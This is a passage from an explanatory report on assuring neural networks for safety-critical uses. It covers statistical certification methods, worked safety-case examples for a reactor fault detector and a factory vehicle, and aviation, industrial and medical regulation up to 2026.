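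Testing can't establish that versions fail independently when failures are very rare. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. A tester who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

### Statistical certificates for opaque models

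In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way to certify a network without access to its weights. A regulator sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range, ε, of disturbances such as glare or a scratched lens that the network must tolerate. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate whether the network's failure probability stays within δ.

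RoMA starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies of it. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or RoMA can transform them into one, it uses that distribution to estimate the probability of a score in the range that counts as failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

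Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system and use aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They call this a proof of concept. They describe the steps but don't certify a real system or say how many images the target would require.

The number can be worked out from Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA uses for its margin. In its one-sided form, a margin of t with confidence 1 − α requires

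n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, that is about 23,000 images, which is feasible. But the margin can't exceed δ, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. If δ is 10⁻⁹, the developer would need 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to process at a million a second. Counting failures would require 4.6 billion error-free trials for the same confidence, so the new method needs 500 million times as much data at this target.

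A small sample is enough to fit a bell curve, but the fitted curve can underestimate the risk of rare failures. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and any score above 0.50 means failure. That limit is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts only about one score in a billion beyond it. RoMA could produce this figure from 1,000 disturbed copies. But if one disturbance in 10,000 makes the network fail for an unrelated reason, a sample of 1,000 copies will include no such failure nine times out of ten, and the estimate will leave that risk out.

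Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact results on collision-avoidance networks and within 0.17 percentage points in a test on text. That is accurate enough for a target of a few per cent but not for one of 10⁻⁹, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as that target.

gRoMA also uses only images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian missed on a clear day would not count against it. The certificate covers only the chosen disturbances, and Levy and Perl accept that random sampling could overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their framework therefore doesn't escape the limits that Butler and Finelli described.

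The more useful part of the proposal is the requirement to set δ publicly and in advance. A developer then can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results, and an independent laboratory can repeat the test. For targets around 1%, this could work well with existing tools.

### From failure rates to safety cases

Butler and Finelli thought engineers could either accept a more modest target or give up trying to measure the failure rate by experiment. Neither option was appealing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concluded that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

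A modest claim about a network's reliability can be enough if engineers give the network a job in which occasional failures are tolerable and use simpler equipment, with a better-known failure rate, to prevent the worst outcome. Johnson and Butler recommend in *Design for Validation* that systems be designed with later analysis in mind, which includes keeping the number of interacting parts small.

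A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which claims rest on a proof, which on a trial, and which have little support.

In the 1990s, Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment, worked on guidelines for assessing neural networks. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (1997), Nabney, Paven and colleagues tested the guidelines on Questar, which identified sleep disorders from recordings of brain activity, and on a prototype that calculated settings for an engine's ignition and fuel injection.

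Both development teams were skilled, but neither had put numerical targets in its specification. Questar's developers set theirs only at the end of the project, when it is tempting to choose targets that the system already meets. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as wakefulness and had no monitor to detect such recordings. The engine team assumed that the random error in its data followed a particular pattern but did not check this.

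Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. That conclusion was reasonable for a diagnostic aid such as Questar, but optimistic for more dangerous uses. Questar's developers compared it with human scoring on 7,200 samples. Even if it had scored every sample correctly and the samples had been independent, the rule of three would only have supported 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 0.04%.

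In 2001, Paulo Lisboa reviewed for the HSE how neural networks were used in safety-related roles across many fields. Kurd and Kelly cited his review in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003) and wrote that such networks had been confined to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. They proposed four criteria that such an argument would have to meet. The right-hand column of the table gives evidence that developers could offer for each criterion in 2026.

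| Criterion | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The network computes the intended function | Tests at new sites, inspection of the model |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Weights that stay fixed after approval |
| It tolerates faulty inputs | Tests with broken sensors, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs |
| It does not produce hazardous outputs | Limits on the output, in some cases a proof |

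The first criterion is still the hardest to meet. Kurd and Kelly wanted an analysis of how the network works internally, not just good test results, and nobody can yet provide one for a large image classifier. Fixing the weights makes the second criterion much easier to meet, but the network then can't adapt to changes in the plant. Kurd and Kelly accepted such trade-offs to make a credible safety argument.

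The fourth is often the most practical, because a separate device can block a dangerous output even if nobody understands why the network produced it. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, says in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that many systems will need a protective layer of this kind, based on fixed rules.

### A safety case for a fault detector

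For example, suppose a chemical reactor could burst if its cooling fails, and the company's target is less than one burst in 100,000 years of operation. A neural fault detector monitors the plant and warns the operator early. Separately, a pressure switch shuts off the supply of chemicals (the trip) when the pressure reaches a set limit, and a relief valve opens if the pressure keeps rising.

Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, the trip fails in one emergency in 200, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. If the trip and valve fail independently, the expected rate of bursts is

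0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per year

That is one burst in 200,000 years, which meets the target. The detector isn't part of the calculation, so the company doesn't have to prove that it catches any faults. If it does catch them early, the operator can fix the cooling and avoid a shutdown.

But a bad detector could make the plant less safe. The IET warns that AI can increase the number of times a safety system has to act. If false alarms led operators to adjust a healthy plant and cause one emergency a year, the expected rate of bursts would rise to about one in 18,000 years. To stay within the target, the detector must cause no more than one extra emergency in ten years. Under the rule of three, showing this takes 30 years of operation without such an emergency, or three years at ten similar plants.

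| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails no more than once in ten years | Plant records | Staff neglect maintenance because they trust the detector |
| The trip works in 199 of 200 emergencies | Manufacturer's failure data, regular tests | Staff postpone the tests |
| The relief valve works 99 times in 100 | Inspections | Residue blocks the valve |
| The detector cannot disable the trip | Separate sensor, wiring and power supply | An engineer later connects the two systems |
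| The detector causes no more than one extra emergency in ten years | Three years of use at ten plants | An update increases false alarms |

The company would need far more evidence if it wanted to remove the relief valve and rely on the detector. The detector and operator together would then have to prevent 99 of every 100 emergencies. Showing this would take about 300 cooling failures without a miss, or 3,000 years at one failure every ten years. Simulating failures would be quicker, but the company would have to show that the simulated failures resemble real ones.

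Multiplying failure rates is safe only if the layers are independent. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Colin Chambers (2025), a scientist at the HSE, applied the same method to a self-driving factory vehicle. His slides do not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy. He assumed that a navigation error would create a risk of collision once in ten years and listed four layers of protection.

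| Layer | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Software that detects abnormal behaviour by the vehicle | 1 in 10 |
| Operator with a remote override | 1 in 10 |
| Separate laser-based collision avoidance | 1 in 100 |
| Emergency stop button | 1 in 10 |

Together these give one collision in a million years, a tenth of the target rate. But the remote override and the stop button both need an alert operator. If a distracted operator would use neither, they should count as one layer, and the vehicle only just meets the target. Chambers also warns that the detection software may share weaknesses with the main network if both learned from similar data. If the software fails whenever the network does, the collision rate rises to ten times the target.

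A conventional trip works only for hazards that a simple device can detect, such as high pressure. No such device can detect a tumour that a radiologist and a network have both missed, so the safety case for a diagnostic network has to rely mainly on trials and on the people who check its outputs.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

Europe's detailed rules for AI in aviation were still proposals in September 2026. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. EASA's guidance on Level 1 and Level 2 systems dates from March 2024. In June 2026, the agency opened a ten-week consultation on the draft that adds Level 3.

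Applicants must still meet the ordinary aviation safety requirements, including the 10⁻⁹ target where a failure would be catastrophic. EASA told the aviation directors that using AI cannot lower safety expectations. It suggested that regulators ask, for example, whether the data are representative, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect drift. It also suggested asking whether the person supervising the system has a realistic job, since EASA does not consider putting a human "in the loop" enough. The paper doesn't specify how many tests a network must pass.

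The US Federal Aviation Administration published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, with no new certification requirements. It distinguishes networks whose weights are fixed from those that keep learning in use. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard on developing learned systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Once regulators recognise such a standard, companies can follow it to show that they comply, though they can usually propose another method.

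A strict development process can't make up for a bad specification. Levy and Perl repeat a claim from 2011 that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software broadly did what its designers had specified, but the design let one faulty sensor cause the software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software had passed verification, but the specified design was unsafe, which is the kind of fault validation is meant to find.

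### Industrial rules

British regulators expect companies to demonstrate that safety-related equipment is safe. The IET explains that companies usually do this for established technology by following recognised standards. IEC 61508 and the standards based on it don't yet cover functions that a network has learned, so a company has to argue from first principles that its equipment is safe. The IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate even the minimum failure rates in these standards.

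The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, offers advice on using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design a safety function. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into preliminary requirements and, as of 2024, was planned for publication in 2026.

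A company can therefore follow TR 5469 closely and still lack an adequate safety case. The IET similarly warns that its own guidance may not be enough to comply with the law. For the reactor, the company's strongest argument would be that its conventional trip and relief valve meet the target without the network.

### Medical rules

In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell most diagnostic networks. Usually it seeks clearance, which requires showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has asked for more evidence when a product was the first of its kind, as IDx-DR was.

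The FDA's guidance, including its January 2025 draft on validation and data drift, is not legally binding, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. The company must still show that its device is safe and effective enough for its route to market, and the evidence for that can vary widely between products.

Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to agree to future changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA described in guidance in December 2024, states what the company intends to change, how it will test each new version and what the risks are. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it tests them as agreed. This stops the company from choosing an easier test after seeing how an update performs, though results from the old network still aren't valid for the new one.

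The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to show that high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, are accurate and robust before they go on sale. Levy and Perl note that the Act sets no acceptable failure rate and doesn't specify what form the evidence must take. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, medical networks still have to meet Europe's existing device rules, which require a clinical evaluation.

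### The cost of demanding too much

Strict requirements can harm people by keeping a useful network out of service. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in the MASAI trial, so waiting for its results may have delayed some women's diagnoses elsewhere. But until researchers had run trials, nobody knew whether AI would help radiologists find more cancers or lead them to overlook some.

Holding a mammography network to aviation's failure rate would make no sense. In Kelly's study, the first radiologist to read each scan missed more than half of the cancers that were eventually found, so a network that misses many could still be an improvement. Levy and Perl acknowledge a similar problem with their own framework, whose cautious margins could lead developers to abandon networks that are safe enough.

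The IET accepts that occasional wrong decisions may be worth the benefit where the consequences are low, for example when a guard separates people from a machine. The same may apply when AI can detect a serious threat that nothing else can. The IET is more doubtful about high-consequence uses, especially where engineers already have established ways to keep the risk tolerable.

EASA matches the evidence it asks for to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. This is better than applying one standard to every network, but a system's actual role may differ from the one in its manual, as the Tempe crash showed. An advisory network can gradually come to make the decisions if staff stop checking its outputs. Regulators should therefore ask for evidence of how often users catch the network's mistakes, and ask again after it has been in use for a year or two.

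Starting with an advisory role also lets a company collect evidence while conventional equipment limits the harm. If 34 similar plants each run a fault detector for a year without a dangerous failure, the company can claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, provided the network stayed the same and the year was typical. This might justify giving the detector a slightly larger role. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at the same 34 plants would take another 10,000 years, so the company should keep the conventional trip.
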